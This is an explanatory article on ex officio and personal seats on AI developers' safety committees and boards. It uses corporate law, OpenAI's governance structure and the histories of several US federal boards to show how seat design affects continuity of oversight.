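# Ex officio seats on AI developers' safety and governance boards

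## What an ex officio seat is and who oversees safety at AI developers

An ex officio seat is a place on a board or committee that belongs to whoever holds a stated office. The Latin phrase means "by virtue of office". When someone new takes the office, they also take the seat, so nobody has to choose a new board member. Governments, charities and universities fill many places this way. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have boards and committees, some of which decide or advise on whether a model is safe enough to release. Their members change over time, and an ex officio seat can keep a place filled through those changes, but it doesn't determine how the person in the seat judges the evidence.

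Robert's Rules of Order is the standard American manual of meeting procedure. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives the example of a club whose bylaws, or internal rules, put the treasurer on the finance committee along with three members appointed by the president. The treasurer sits ex officio, meaning because of the office she holds. If she resigns in March and the club elects a new treasurer in April, he automatically joins the committee as soon as he is elected. The other three hold personal appointments. When one of them leaves, the president has to choose a replacement, and whoever takes over that person's day job has no claim to the seat.

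Other seats are filled by election, usually for a fixed term. Section 5220 of California's Corporations Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers elected, designated and ex officio directors of nonprofit public benefit corporations, which are broadly charities. Elected directors serve terms of at most four years, or six if the corporation has no members, and the term is one year if the bylaws don't set one. Designated directors are chosen by a "designator", a person or body with the right to pick them. An ex officio director serves for as long as he or she holds the other office, and then the successor to that office takes the seat.

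In the middle category, the right to pick a director can itself belong to an office. For example, bylaws might let the chair of a sister charity, whoever that is, choose one member of the board. That right passes to each new chair, but the person chosen still holds a personal appointment. The same is true when an AI company's chief executive picks the members of an internal safety group.

### Ex officio members can vote

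The term "ex officio" describes how someone came to hold a board seat and has no bearing on what they may do in it. Many people take it to mean "without a vote", which Nonprofit Law Blog's *Ex Officio Director*, a lawyer's explainer, lists as a common mistake among nonprofits. A board that writes "ex officio director" into its bylaws when it means "non-voting" may give that person a legal claim to vote.

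Under Robert's Rules of Order, all ex officio members have the same rights as other members, including the right to vote. Part of the confusion about their voting rights may come from two special cases involving the quorum, the number of members who must take part for a body to act validly. A president whom the bylaws put on every committee does not count towards each committee's quorum, and neither does an outsider to the organisation, such as a state governor who sits on a private college's board because of that office. Both can still vote. A law or the organisation's own bylaws can replace any of these default rules.

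Section 5047 of California's Corporations Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5047*, covers anyone whom the articles or bylaws make a director because of a position inside or outside the corporation. Unless those documents limit the person's right to vote, he or she "shall be a director for all purposes", with the same rights and obligations as the other directors. Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation they serve, so an ex officio director cannot act merely as a delegate of the office that confers the seat.

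Conversely, a person without authority to vote is not a director, whatever their title. A committee of the State Bar of California (2008) listed director voting rights first among the points it wanted the legislature to clarify, and a later bill, the California Legislature's *Nonprofit corporations* (2014), proposed this rule. The current text dates from January 2016. A person who attends meetings and receives the papers but cannot vote is accurately called an observer.

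Section 5047 does not bind the big AI developers, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, and Microsoft is a Washington one. Nonprofit Law Blog points out that not every state's law addresses ex officio directors. The California rule is still a good guide to any company's arrangements, because applying it means checking the governing document to see who votes.

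### The successor test

Company announcements are imprecise about this, and bylaws are often private. Most cases can be settled by asking whether the next person to hold the office would take the seat without a separate decision. For example, someone has to choose a new treasurer, but if the treasurer then joins the finance committee without a further decision, the committee seat is ex officio.

A job title beside a member's name does not by itself show that the seat is ex officio. When OpenAI (2024) announced a safety committee of its board, it listed five employees with their titles, including the head of preparedness. Readers cannot tell from such a list whether the next head of preparedness would have inherited the seat or whether the board wanted that particular person.

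A custom of giving the chief executive a board seat does not make the seat ex officio. Suppose a company has put its last three chief executives on the board, each by a separate vote. The fourth will very likely get a seat too, but the voters could refuse.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, would join its board and its safety committee. The Foundation cited his research record, his independence and his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates frontier models. This is clearly a personal appointment rather than an ex officio one, so if Christiano left, the next senior technical adviser at CAISI would have no claim on the seat.

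An office can carry powers without carrying a board seat. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other officers may propose changes to the framework. This power belongs to whoever holds those posts at the time, but it does not give them a seat on any board.

### Three layers of oversight

Safety oversight at an AI developer has three layers: the board of directors with its committees, internal groups that advise management, and bodies outside the company.

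The board has the final say over management and can hand part of its work to a committee of directors. OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission). The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Most of the people on one board also sit on the other. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees safety and can require safeguards or halt a release. The AI researcher Zico Kolter chairs the committee and attends the Group's board as an observer. In late 2025 the committee had four members, all on the Foundation's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Inside Philanthropy names two of the others as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general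 who led the National Security Agency. Christiano is the newest member.

Below the board, groups of senior staff study the test results and advise the people who run the company. They work from a frontier safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for in its models, what safeguards it requires when it finds them, and who makes the decision. OpenAI has two. It published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The April 2025 version of its older *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's own approach in more detail.

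That older document sets up the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). For each release within its scope, SAG reviews the evidence and then recommends deployment, asks for more evaluation of the safeguards, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without SAG's participation. The SSC can review that decision and the board can reverse it. The leadership that receives SAG's advice also appoints its chair and, for one year at a time, its members. The framework gives no officer an automatic place on SAG, so on the successor test these are personal appointments, in effect made by the chief executive.

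The outside layer consists of research organisations, government institutes and regulators. They have no seats on the company's boards, and their influence depends on access or on law. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The company largely decides whether to grant such access. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts but is not required to. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a stronger position because they secured commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its restructuring in 2025.

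The other three developers have the same layers, filled by different people. At Anthropic, an outside trust selects some of the board's directors. Below the board, an executive called the responsible scaling officer is in charge of carrying out the company's framework. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its top board is Alphabet's, and DeepMind's own executives and senior researchers sit on its internal safety councils. Microsoft's directors handle responsible AI through a board committee on environmental, social and public policy matters, while senior executives sit on an internal Responsible AI Council. All three also publish frameworks and use outside testers.

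### Whether the seat stays filled, and whether the standard holds

An ex officio seat keeps a place on the body filled when leaders change, but it doesn't ensure that the body goes on applying the same standards. People who propose these seats for the sake of "stability" can easily have both continuity of membership and continuity of judgement in mind.

An ex officio seat can stay filled without providing consistent judgment, as OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis illustrates. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, went through two interim chief executives, and had Altman back by 22 November. Of the six directors in place when that week began, only D'Angelo was on the new initial board. A seat attached to the chief executive's office would have done little to preserve continuity. Three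 different people would have held it in five days, with no reason to expect that they would read a safety report the same way.

Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups. Such a law would have some value, since a company could otherwise dissolve the committee. Who should sit on the committee and how strict they should be are separate questions.

Written standards can carry some judgement from one seat holder to the next, but the central test in the Preparedness Framework is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two careful people could disagree about "sufficiently" given the same results. The SSC has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, quotes Kolter's court testimony that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The group adds that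 the public does not know when or why, so outsiders cannot judge whether four other members would have requested the same delays, or whether next year's committee will request similar ones.

The standard can also have gaps that every new holder inherits. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI because its framework still set out no safeguards for models with critical cyber capabilities, its highest category, when it had already classed a forthcoming model at that level. OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it would update the document. Until it did, the members of SAG and the SSC had to decide for themselves what safeguards were enough, regardless of how their seats were assigned.

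Continuity of judgement is not always desirable, because a committee that has been too lenient will stay too lenient if each new member carries on as before. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. If that view makes the SSC stricter, a change in membership will have changed its judgement, and many people who worry about AI safety would call that an improvement. Under OpenAI's own rules for SAG, leadership may reappoint members to keep knowledge and experience in the group, but the one-year terms also leave room for new people who may see things differently.

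## How a seat passes from one holder to the next

A seat passes to a new holder in five stages: the old holder leaves, the seat is vacant, someone may fill it temporarily, a permanent successor arrives, and the successor learns the work. Some of the rules for these stages are in company law and others are in the bylaws or the resolution that set up the committee, but some stages may have no rule.

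At a hypothetical AI developer, one seat on the board's safety committee belongs to whoever is the company's head of preparedness. Another belongs to an outside researcher whom the board picked by name, much as the OpenAI Foundation picked Paul Christiano. Both must be directors, because the company is a Delaware corporation and Delaware allows only directors to sit on a board committee.

### Leaving the job without leaving the board

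In a club or a California charity, a head of preparedness who loses the job also loses the board seat that came with it, but in Delaware the person may keep the seat. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* keeps each director in office until a successor is "elected and qualified" or until the director resigns or is removed. A chief executive who has been dismissed can therefore remain on the board with a full vote. The other directors can't vote the person out, because Section 141 gives the power of removal to the holders of a majority of the shares.

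The usual remedy is a resignation agreed in advance. Section 141(b) lets a resignation take effect "upon the happening of an event", so a company can ask each new chief executive to sign a letter on joining the board, before any dispute arises, that resigns the directorship on the day the job ends. The section expressly allows one kind of advance resignation to be irrevocable, which depends on the director failing to win a set share of the vote at re-election. It has no such wording for a resignation tied to employment, so there is some doubt about whether the letter would bind a director who tried to withdraw it before the job ended.

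A company's bylaws could instead require a certain director to be the serving head of preparedness, because the section permits "other qualifications for directors". But the section doesn't list losing a qualification among the ways a directorship ends, so the advance resignation looks safer.

Section 141 does not mention ex officio directors. In an ordinary Delaware company with shareholders, the nearest equivalent is for the officer to promise to resign from the board when leaving office and for shareholders to promise to elect the next officer to the board. The second step depends on the shareholders keeping their promise. A nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation has more freedom, because the section lets a corporation without stock depart from these rules in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

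The outside researcher can leave more simply, because a director can resign at any time by written or electronic notice. The resignation takes effect on delivery unless it names a later date or event. (In clubs that follow Robert's Rules of Order, a resignation is only a request, which the member can withdraw until the chair puts it to the meeting.) If the researcher's term runs out, by default he or she stays until a successor arrives. The US Code (2020) gives the same right to the appointed board members of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits. A personal appointee can therefore remain after the term ends, whereas someone in a truly ex officio seat loses it on leaving the office it depends on.

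### The empty seat and the quorum

Filling the two vacancies now depends on different people. Under section 223 of Delaware's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a majority of the directors still in office may fill an ordinary vacancy, even if they are too few for a quorum, and so may a sole remaining director, unless the certificate or bylaws provide otherwise. The board could therefore fill the researcher's seat within days if it has a candidate.

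The board can't fill the head of preparedness's seat until somebody holds the job. Under Section 142, the board fills a vacant corporate office unless the bylaws provide otherwise. But a head of preparedness is more likely to be an employee whom management hires, so the directors may be unable to complete the committee until the chief executive settles on a candidate.

Meanwhile, the empty seat may still count when the quorum is calculated. For a full board, section 141(b) sets the default quorum at a majority of the total number of directors, and the courts include vacant seats in that total. In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), Delaware's Court of Chancery considered a three-seat board on which George Farley became the sole remaining director in February 2016. He then issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held both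 acts invalid because one director out of three is not a majority. He couldn't act by written consent either, since that requires as many directors as a meeting would.

Farley had tried to find a second director, but everyone he asked refused, including former colleagues and a retired admiral. Two law firms worked on the share issue without questioning his authority to act alone, and the company didn't raise the point in its first complaint against him in 2018. A board can evidently fail for years to notice that it has lost the power to act. The court held, however, that it could validate the acts afterwards, because the company itself had the power to issue shares and pay its officers, and only the authorization had failed. For a safety committee, validation might come too late. If the committee ordered a halt to a release without a quorum, management would have an argument for ignoring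 the order.

Vacancies are less likely to prevent a Delaware board committee from acting than the full board, because the default committee quorum under section 141(c)(4) is a majority of the directors "then serving" on the committee. With four members, as the SSC had in late 2025, the quorum is three. If two resigned, the remaining two could still act if both took part. A four-seat board with two vacancies would lack a quorum, because it would still need three directors. OpenAI may have set a different committee quorum, since the bylaws or a board resolution can raise it or lower it to as little as one third of the members serving.

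Lawyers who advise public bodies have also debated whether to count vacant seats when setting a quorum. Allen (2014), in *Quorum Calculations*, written for the University of North Carolina's School of Government, favors leaving them out. If a seven-member advisory board has three vacancies and counts them, all four remaining members must attend, and a single absence cancels the meeting. If the vacancies don't count, three members are enough. The drawback is that two people, a majority of those three, can then make a decision meant for seven.

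### Acting holders and delegates

When an office that carries a board seat falls vacant, the company usually names an acting or interim head. That person also takes the board seat if the governing document provides for it, as US law does for the acting Comptroller of the Currency, who sits and votes on the FDIC's board. Without such a clause, there are reasonable arguments both ways. The acting head does the job, which suggests that the seat should come with it. But the appointer has not yet chosen anyone to hold the office, and may have picked the stand-in for a few weeks of routine management without considering board votes.

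Directors of a Delaware company must be elected, so by default an interim officer gets a vote on the board only if someone with the power to elect directors elects that officer.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July 2026 that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as OpenAI's head of safety systems and that Saachi Jain had become interim head. The head of safety systems is another of the officers who may propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no provision for interim heads. This made little practical difference, because SAG and the executive leadership can also propose changes. It would matter much more if the post carried a vote on a board committee.

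An officeholder who is ill or travelling may want to send a deputy. Robert's Rules of Order forbids proxy voting unless the law or the bylaws authorize it, because members are supposed to deliberate together before they vote. Delaware's committee rule has much the same effect. The board can name alternate members in advance, and the bylaws can let the members present unanimously choose a substitute for someone absent or disqualified, but in both cases the substitute must already be a director. The deputy head of preparedness, who isn't a director, could attend at the committee's invitation and answer questions, but couldn't vote.

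The company writes its own rules for groups below the board. OpenAI lets its chief executive delegate the final decision on a release, but the Preparedness Framework's rules for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) don't mention delegates, acting members or a quorum. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so SAG could probably keep working through several vacancies as long as it had a chair.

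### The successor and the briefing

A true ex officio seat fills as soon as the company appoints a permanent head of preparedness. Replacing the researcher takes longer because it requires a search and a vote, but the board can then ask how a candidate would handle the committee's work. The new head of preparedness can take the seat without ever answering such questions, even if management hired them mainly to run a large technical team.

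Either successor could approve a decision before attending a meeting. Directors may act without a meeting if all of them consent in writing, and section 141(f) lets a person who isn't yet a director sign a consent up to 60 days before it takes effect, as long as he or she is a director by then.

Section 141 does not require the company to brief a new director. It does protect directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records and on reports from its officers, so the quality of those records matters. Minutes alone are not enough, because under Robert's Rules of Order they record what a meeting did and should leave out what people said. A successor could learn from them that the committee delayed a model in March, but not what argument persuaded it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further for SAG by committing the company to document the reports SAG receives and SAG's "decision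 and reasoning". A new member who reads that file can at least see how predecessors weighed a borderline result.

The board's other source of institutional memory is the members who stay on. Delaware lets a company divide its directors into as many as three classes whose terms expire in different years, so that most of the board remains after each election. An ex officio seat can't be staggered this way because it turns over when the office does, even if two other members left the week before.

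### When the office changes or disappears

A seat tied to an office also depends on the office continuing to exist. Renaming the office causes the least trouble. If the head of preparedness becomes the head of frontier risk with the same duties, most readers of the bylaws would let the seat follow, and a phrase such as "or any successor office" would remove the doubt. Splitting the job is worse, because two or three people could then plausibly claim the seat. If the company abolishes the office, nobody can hold the seat, but on a full board it may still be included in the total used to calculate the quorum.

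Congress faced the problem of an abolished office in 2010, when it voted to close the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator whose director had a seat on the FDIC's board. It preserved the seat by amending the statute to give it to the director of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as the notes to the US Code record.

In a company, the people who can reorganize an office may also control the document that names it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers to the head of preparedness by title. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded that official's team and split its work by subject. OpenAI disputes the report. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes then go to the SSC for oversight, and the company publishes them within 30 days, so a rewrite would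 at least be visible. If the head of preparedness held a committee seat, the safest course would be to let only the board decide which office inherits the seat.

### How often the seat is filled, and by whom

The two kinds of seat trade off length of service against speed of replacement. If holders serve for an average time T and the average gap before the next one starts is g, the seat is filled for a share T/(T + g) of the time. The illustrative figures below assume an office that changes hands often but refills in about five weeks, and a personally appointed director who serves for four years and takes six months to replace.

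| | Ex officio seat | Personal appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Average tenure, T | 1.5 years | 4 years |
| Average gap, g | 0.1 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of time filled | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Average time the sitting holder has served | 0.75 years | 2 years |
| Share of time with a holder past the first year | 31% | 67% |

The fourth row gives the average time a holder has served at a random moment when the seat is filled. If all tenures are equally long, this is T/2, because the moment falls on average halfway through a tenure. Uneven tenures raise the average because long ones take up more of the calendar. If holders alternately served six months and two and a half years, T would still be 1.5 years, but the average would rise from 0.75 to about 1.1 years. The last row measures how much of the time the seat has a holder with more than a year's service, which for the ex officio seat is only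 half a year in each 1.6-year cycle.

On these numbers, the ex officio seat changes hands more often and its holders have less experience in it. But they may also bring knowledge from their work at the company. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, so he would have brought about three years of inside knowledge to any seat attached to the job. An outside director with two years on the board might know less about how the company tests its models but more about how the committee has used its powers.

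The ex officio seat's advantage in occupancy is also easily lost, especially when tenures are short, because it depends on the ratio of g to T. With T at 1.5 years, the seat's occupancy falls to the director's 88.9% once the average gap reaches about ten weeks. If the average gap is six months, the seat is filled only 75% of the time.

OpenAI's head of preparedness job suggests that longer gaps are realistic. Aleksander Madry left the job for other work in mid-2024, and two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then oversaw the area. Weng later left the company and Quiñonero Candela went to run recruiting, which left no dedicated permanent head. In December 2025, the company was advertising for one (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If a board seat had been attached to the job, the length of the vacancy would depend on whether the two executives counted as acting holders. If they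 didn't, the seat would have been empty for around a year and a half by then.

### Seats that empty together

A committee can survive one long vacancy, but several at once are more dangerous, and averages for single seats don't show that risk. In another hypothetical example, a committee has five seats and a fixed quorum of three, and each seat is filled 90% of the time.

If vacancies occur independently of one another, all five seats are filled 59.0% of the time, exactly four 32.8% and exactly three 7.3%. The committee therefore has a quorum 99.1% of the time and cannot act for about three days a year.

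Now suppose three of the seats are always vacant at the same time, perhaps because they belong to three posts in one department. Each is still filled 90% of the time, and the committee still has four and a half members on average. But when those three are vacant, at most two members remain, so the committee has a quorum only 90% of the time and cannot act for more than five weeks a year.

Real committees will fall somewhere between the two cases. A single reorganization can remove several offices, and a new chief executive may replace several officers in the same month. When one person holds seats on two bodies, as most of OpenAI's directors do, a single resignation empties both seats. Giving three safety officers a seat each protects a committee less from turnover if all three report to one executive, because the arrangement is then closer to giving that executive's department one large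 seat.

A lower quorum lets a committee act more often. With a quorum of two, the committee in the second case could act 98.1% of the time. Delaware's default for committees is looser still, since it counts only serving members and lets those who remain carry on. Under either rule, the committee keeps its legal power when only two members, or even one, are left to use it, and the missing members may be the ones who understood the test results. A board that dislikes this can set a higher minimum in the resolution that creates the committee, but there will then be more days when the committee can't act.

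If the committee lacks a quorum during those days, a release that needs its approval is delayed, but a release that goes ahead by default proceeds because the committee can't intervene. OpenAI's arrangements are closer to the second case, because a release goes ahead on management's decision unless the SSC acts to stop it.

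## Government boards whose members sit by office

AI developers' safety committees are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence on ex officio seats comes from older institutions. Four American federal bodies have gone through changes of leadership with very different results. The FDIC, the deposit insurer, gives two of its board seats to the heads of other agencies. The Federal Reserve Board had two similar seats until Congress abolished them. The members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board are all appointed as individuals, as were the technology executives on a short-lived government board on AI safety.

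### The FDIC

A five-member board runs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Under the US Code, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sit on the board by office. The president appoints the other three members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and picks one of them to chair the board for five years. At most three of the five members may belong to the same political party.

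The rule that seats an acting comptroller also covers an acting CFPB director. It applies when the office is vacant or the officeholder is absent or unable to work. Until Congress widened the rule in 1959, an acting comptroller could sit only while the comptroller was away from Washington. No one can stand in for the three appointed members. If the chair leaves, the vice chair runs the board, but the seat stays empty until the president nominates a replacement and the Senate confirms them.

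In 2021 the two ex officio seats on the FDIC board gave Democrats a majority without any new appointment to the FDIC itself. Jelena McWilliams, whom President Donald Trump had appointed, was still chair, but she was the only Republican among four directors, according to The Hill's *FDIC chairman appointed by Trump resigns*. One of the three Democrats was Martin Gruenberg, a former chair. The other two sat on the board because of offices that President Biden's administration had filled. Rohit Chopra had what the law firm Orrick (2022) called an "automatic board seat" as CFPB director, and Michael Hsu sat as acting comptroller.

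The new majority wanted to review the policy on bank mergers. Biden had called for stronger merger oversight in an executive order that July, and the three Democrats drafted a request for public comment on how the FDIC applied the Bank Merger Act. According to Mondaq's summary of Chopra's account, they tried several times to get FDIC staff to review the draft, but failed. They then held a notational vote, in which members vote in writing on a circulated document without meeting. On 9 December Chopra and Gruenberg announced that the board had approved the request, and they told the FDIC's executive secretary to record the vote and send the text for publication. The FDIC replied that it had taken no such vote. A letter to Biden, published by the Senate Banking Committee, supported the FDIC's position.

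The argument continued in public at a board meeting on 14 December. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Board Members Spar Over Agency Procedures* (2021) reports that Chopra moved to add the vote to the minutes and McWilliams ruled the motion out of order. She relied on the general counsel's opinion that the three had not validly circulated the document, according to American Banker's *FDIC board members spar publicly as rift deepens*. Chopra then moved to publish the request, and McWilliams declined to open the matter for discussion.

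The opponents of FDIC chair McWilliams had a good legal argument. Representative Maxine Waters compared the FDIC with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of financial regulators. Congress requires the council's chair to vote in favor before the council can place a nonbank company under enhanced supervision. Congress wrote no such rule for the FDIC, so the FDIC's chair has no veto. But McWilliams controlled the agenda, which for a few weeks had much the same effect as a veto, since even three votes out of four weren't enough to get an item into the minutes.

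McWilliams announced on 31 December that she would leave on 4 February 2022, more than a year before the end of her term as chair. In a newspaper article, she accused the Democratic directors of "a hostile takeover". The FDIC issued the request for comment in March under acting chair Gruenberg, according to RegReport's *Following December kerfuffle, FDIC issues Bank Merger Act info request* (2022).

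Three years later the majority changed back in a similar way. In September 2024 the board had adopted a stricter merger policy by three votes to two, with Gruenberg, Chopra and Hsu in favor. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and by mid-February all three had left. Travis Hill, a Republican who had voted against the policy, became acting chair. Rodney Hood and Russell Vought took the two ex officio seats as acting comptroller and acting CFPB director. In May 2025 the FDIC rescinded the 2024 policy and restored the earlier one.

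| Seat | December 2021 | March 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comptroller of the Currency | Michael Hsu (acting) | Rodney Hood (acting) | Jonathan Gould |
| CFPB director | Rohit Chopra | Russell Vought (acting) | Russell Vought (acting) |
| Appointed | Jelena McWilliams (chair) | Travis Hill (acting chair) | Travis Hill (chair) |
| Appointed | Martin Gruenberg | Vacant | Vacant |
| Appointed | Vacant | Vacant | Vacant |

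The ex officio seats had a holder on all three dates, although four of the six entries are acting officials whom the Senate had not confirmed for the job. The appointed seats were filled much less often. The last two are harder to fill because the board already has three Republicans, so under the limit on party membership the president would have to nominate people from outside his own party.

The two ex officio seats on the FDIC's five-member board made continuity of judgement harder to maintain, because they gave each new administration two votes within months. A 2020 Supreme Court decision sped up the change by allowing the president to dismiss the CFPB's director without cause. The case wasn't about the FDIC, but the CFPB's director sits on its board, so the decision made one FDIC director much easier to replace. A company could have the same effect on a safety committee by changing who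 can dismiss an officer who sits on it, without changing the committee's own rules.

Bank merger policy can reasonably follow elections, so many people would see nothing wrong with the FDIC's reversals. Similar reversals would be a more serious fault in a committee meant to keep a safety standard steady while the leadership changes.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether the government's counterterrorism work gives enough weight to privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and a quorum of three, the same numbers as the hypothetical committee in the last section. Nobody sits on it by office, because the president nominates each member and the Senate confirms them to six-year terms.

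On 27 January 2025 the Trump administration told two of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, that it was removing them, according to the *Complaint* (2025) they later filed. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, was already due to leave. The Record reported that these departures left the board with one Republican member and no quorum. The board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work the members had already approved.

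That same week, on 1 February, Trump dismissed Chopra as CFPB director. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became acting director, and Vought replaced him within days. Each became an FDIC director because the head of the CFPB sits on the FDIC's board. The president had removed people from both boards, but the FDIC's ex officio seat was filled almost immediately, while the privacy board stopped taking decisions.

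Ex officio seats would probably have kept the privacy board's quorum too. However, the obvious candidates, such as the attorney general or the director of national intelligence, help run the programs the board is supposed to examine. A board of such officials could always meet, but it might protect privacy less than a board without a quorum.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and a federal district court ruled for them on 21 May. The statute doesn't state when a president may remove a member, but the court decided that the president needed cause to do so. Its *Memorandum Opinion* describes the body as "an independent, nonpartisan board of experts". On 1 July, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling (D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2025). On 18 July, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension (D.C. Circuit, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States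 Privacy and Civil Liberties*, 2025).

In October 2025 the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute over the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court ruled for the president in June 2026. Presidents now have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*.

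The privacy board case was still open in mid-November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the case could affect how other agencies operate. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the appeals court heard arguments a few days later over removals from two little-known government boards. The privacy board was very probably one of them.

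Even if LeBlanc and Felten won, the board might not regain its quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten's ended on 29 January 2025, two days after his removal. The law would have let Felten stay for at most one more year while the Senate considered a successor, and that year is over, so he could not return. The board would then have two members, LeBlanc and the one who stayed on, and would still need a third whom the president is willing to nominate.

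### Why Congress took two officials off the Federal Reserve Board

Congress once had the opposite worry, that an ex officio seat gave an office too much influence over a body that ought to be independent of it. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 made the Treasury Secretary chairman of the Federal Reserve Board and the Comptroller of the Currency a member. Five presidential appointees sat with them, and a sixth joined after 1922. Because the comptroller's office is part of the Treasury, the department then had two of the eight votes.

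The Banking Act of 1935 removed the secretary of the Treasury and the comptroller of the currency from the Federal Reserve Board, and they gave up their seats on 1 February 1936. The act also created the present Board of Governors, whose seven members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Members serve staggered fourteen-year terms, so a single president can't normally replace the whole board.

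Senator Carter Glass of Virginia, who led the Senate's work on the 1935 bill, pressed for the change. He had steered the 1913 act through the House and chaired the board as Treasury Secretary from December 1918 to early 1920. He argued from that experience that the secretary had too much influence and could treat the board as a branch of the Treasury.

The conflict of interest arises because the Treasury borrows and so benefits from low interest rates, while a central bank sometimes has to raise rates to control inflation. In 1919, the Treasury under Glass resisted higher rates because it was still financing the debt from the First World War.

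So the secretary's seat provided a kind of continuity, because every secretary had to borrow and each new one inherited that pressure along with the chairmanship. A safety seat attached to an office responsible for launching products would have a similar fault, and changing the officeholder wouldn't fix it.

Congress did not object to ex officio seats in general. The same act that took the comptroller off the Federal Reserve Board kept him on the board of the FDIC, which then had only three members. The Treasury still influenced the Federal Reserve after losing its seats there, evidently by applying pressure from outside the board. From 1942 the Federal Reserve held down interest rates on government debt to help pay for the Second World War, and it continued until it reached an agreement with the Treasury in March 1951.

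### The government's AI Safety and Security Board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. GeekWire reported 22 members. Fortune (2024) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia among them, along with the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also a member.

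Under the Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security appointed up to 35 members to the board. Many were chief executives and elected officials, but they did not hold their seats by virtue of those offices. They served two-year terms, renewable twice, and the secretary could dismiss them at any time.

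Adam Selipsky joined the board as chief executive of Amazon Web Services, but Matt Garman took over that job soon afterwards, in June 2024. Garman would have needed his own appointment to the board. Selipsky could have stayed, since the notice has no rule that ends a membership when the member changes jobs. But it classes every member as a "Representative Member", which in federal practice means someone who speaks for an outside organisation or group, and Selipsky would have had little basis for representing the company once he was no longer its chief executive.

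The only true ex officio seat belonged to the secretary, who chaired the board without a vote. Alejandro Mayorkas, the first to hold it, said in November 2024 that he hoped the board would last into the next administration, according to FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board*. The seat passed to Benjamine Huffman when he became acting secretary on 20 January 2025. That day he dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. In a memo seen by Reuters, he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources".

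The acting secretary, who chaired the board by office, dismissed all the other members on his first day. He could do this because the power to appoint members belonged to the secretary, and an acting secretary had the same power to dismiss them as a confirmed one. Neither the advisers' personal standing nor the size of their companies protected them.

Trump had also revoked the executive order behind the board on 20 January, but the board formally existed until 7 March, when the secretary abolished it and seven other advisory bodies in the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The board had lasted a little over ten months.

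Ex officio seats for the chief executives would not have prevented the board's closure, because the secretary had the power to close the whole board. They would also have given each company a standing right to advise on government policy towards its own products, whoever was running it. The board could only advise and had no power over the release of a model, so its closure removed a source of advice but no formal check on the companies.

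### What carries over to an AI company

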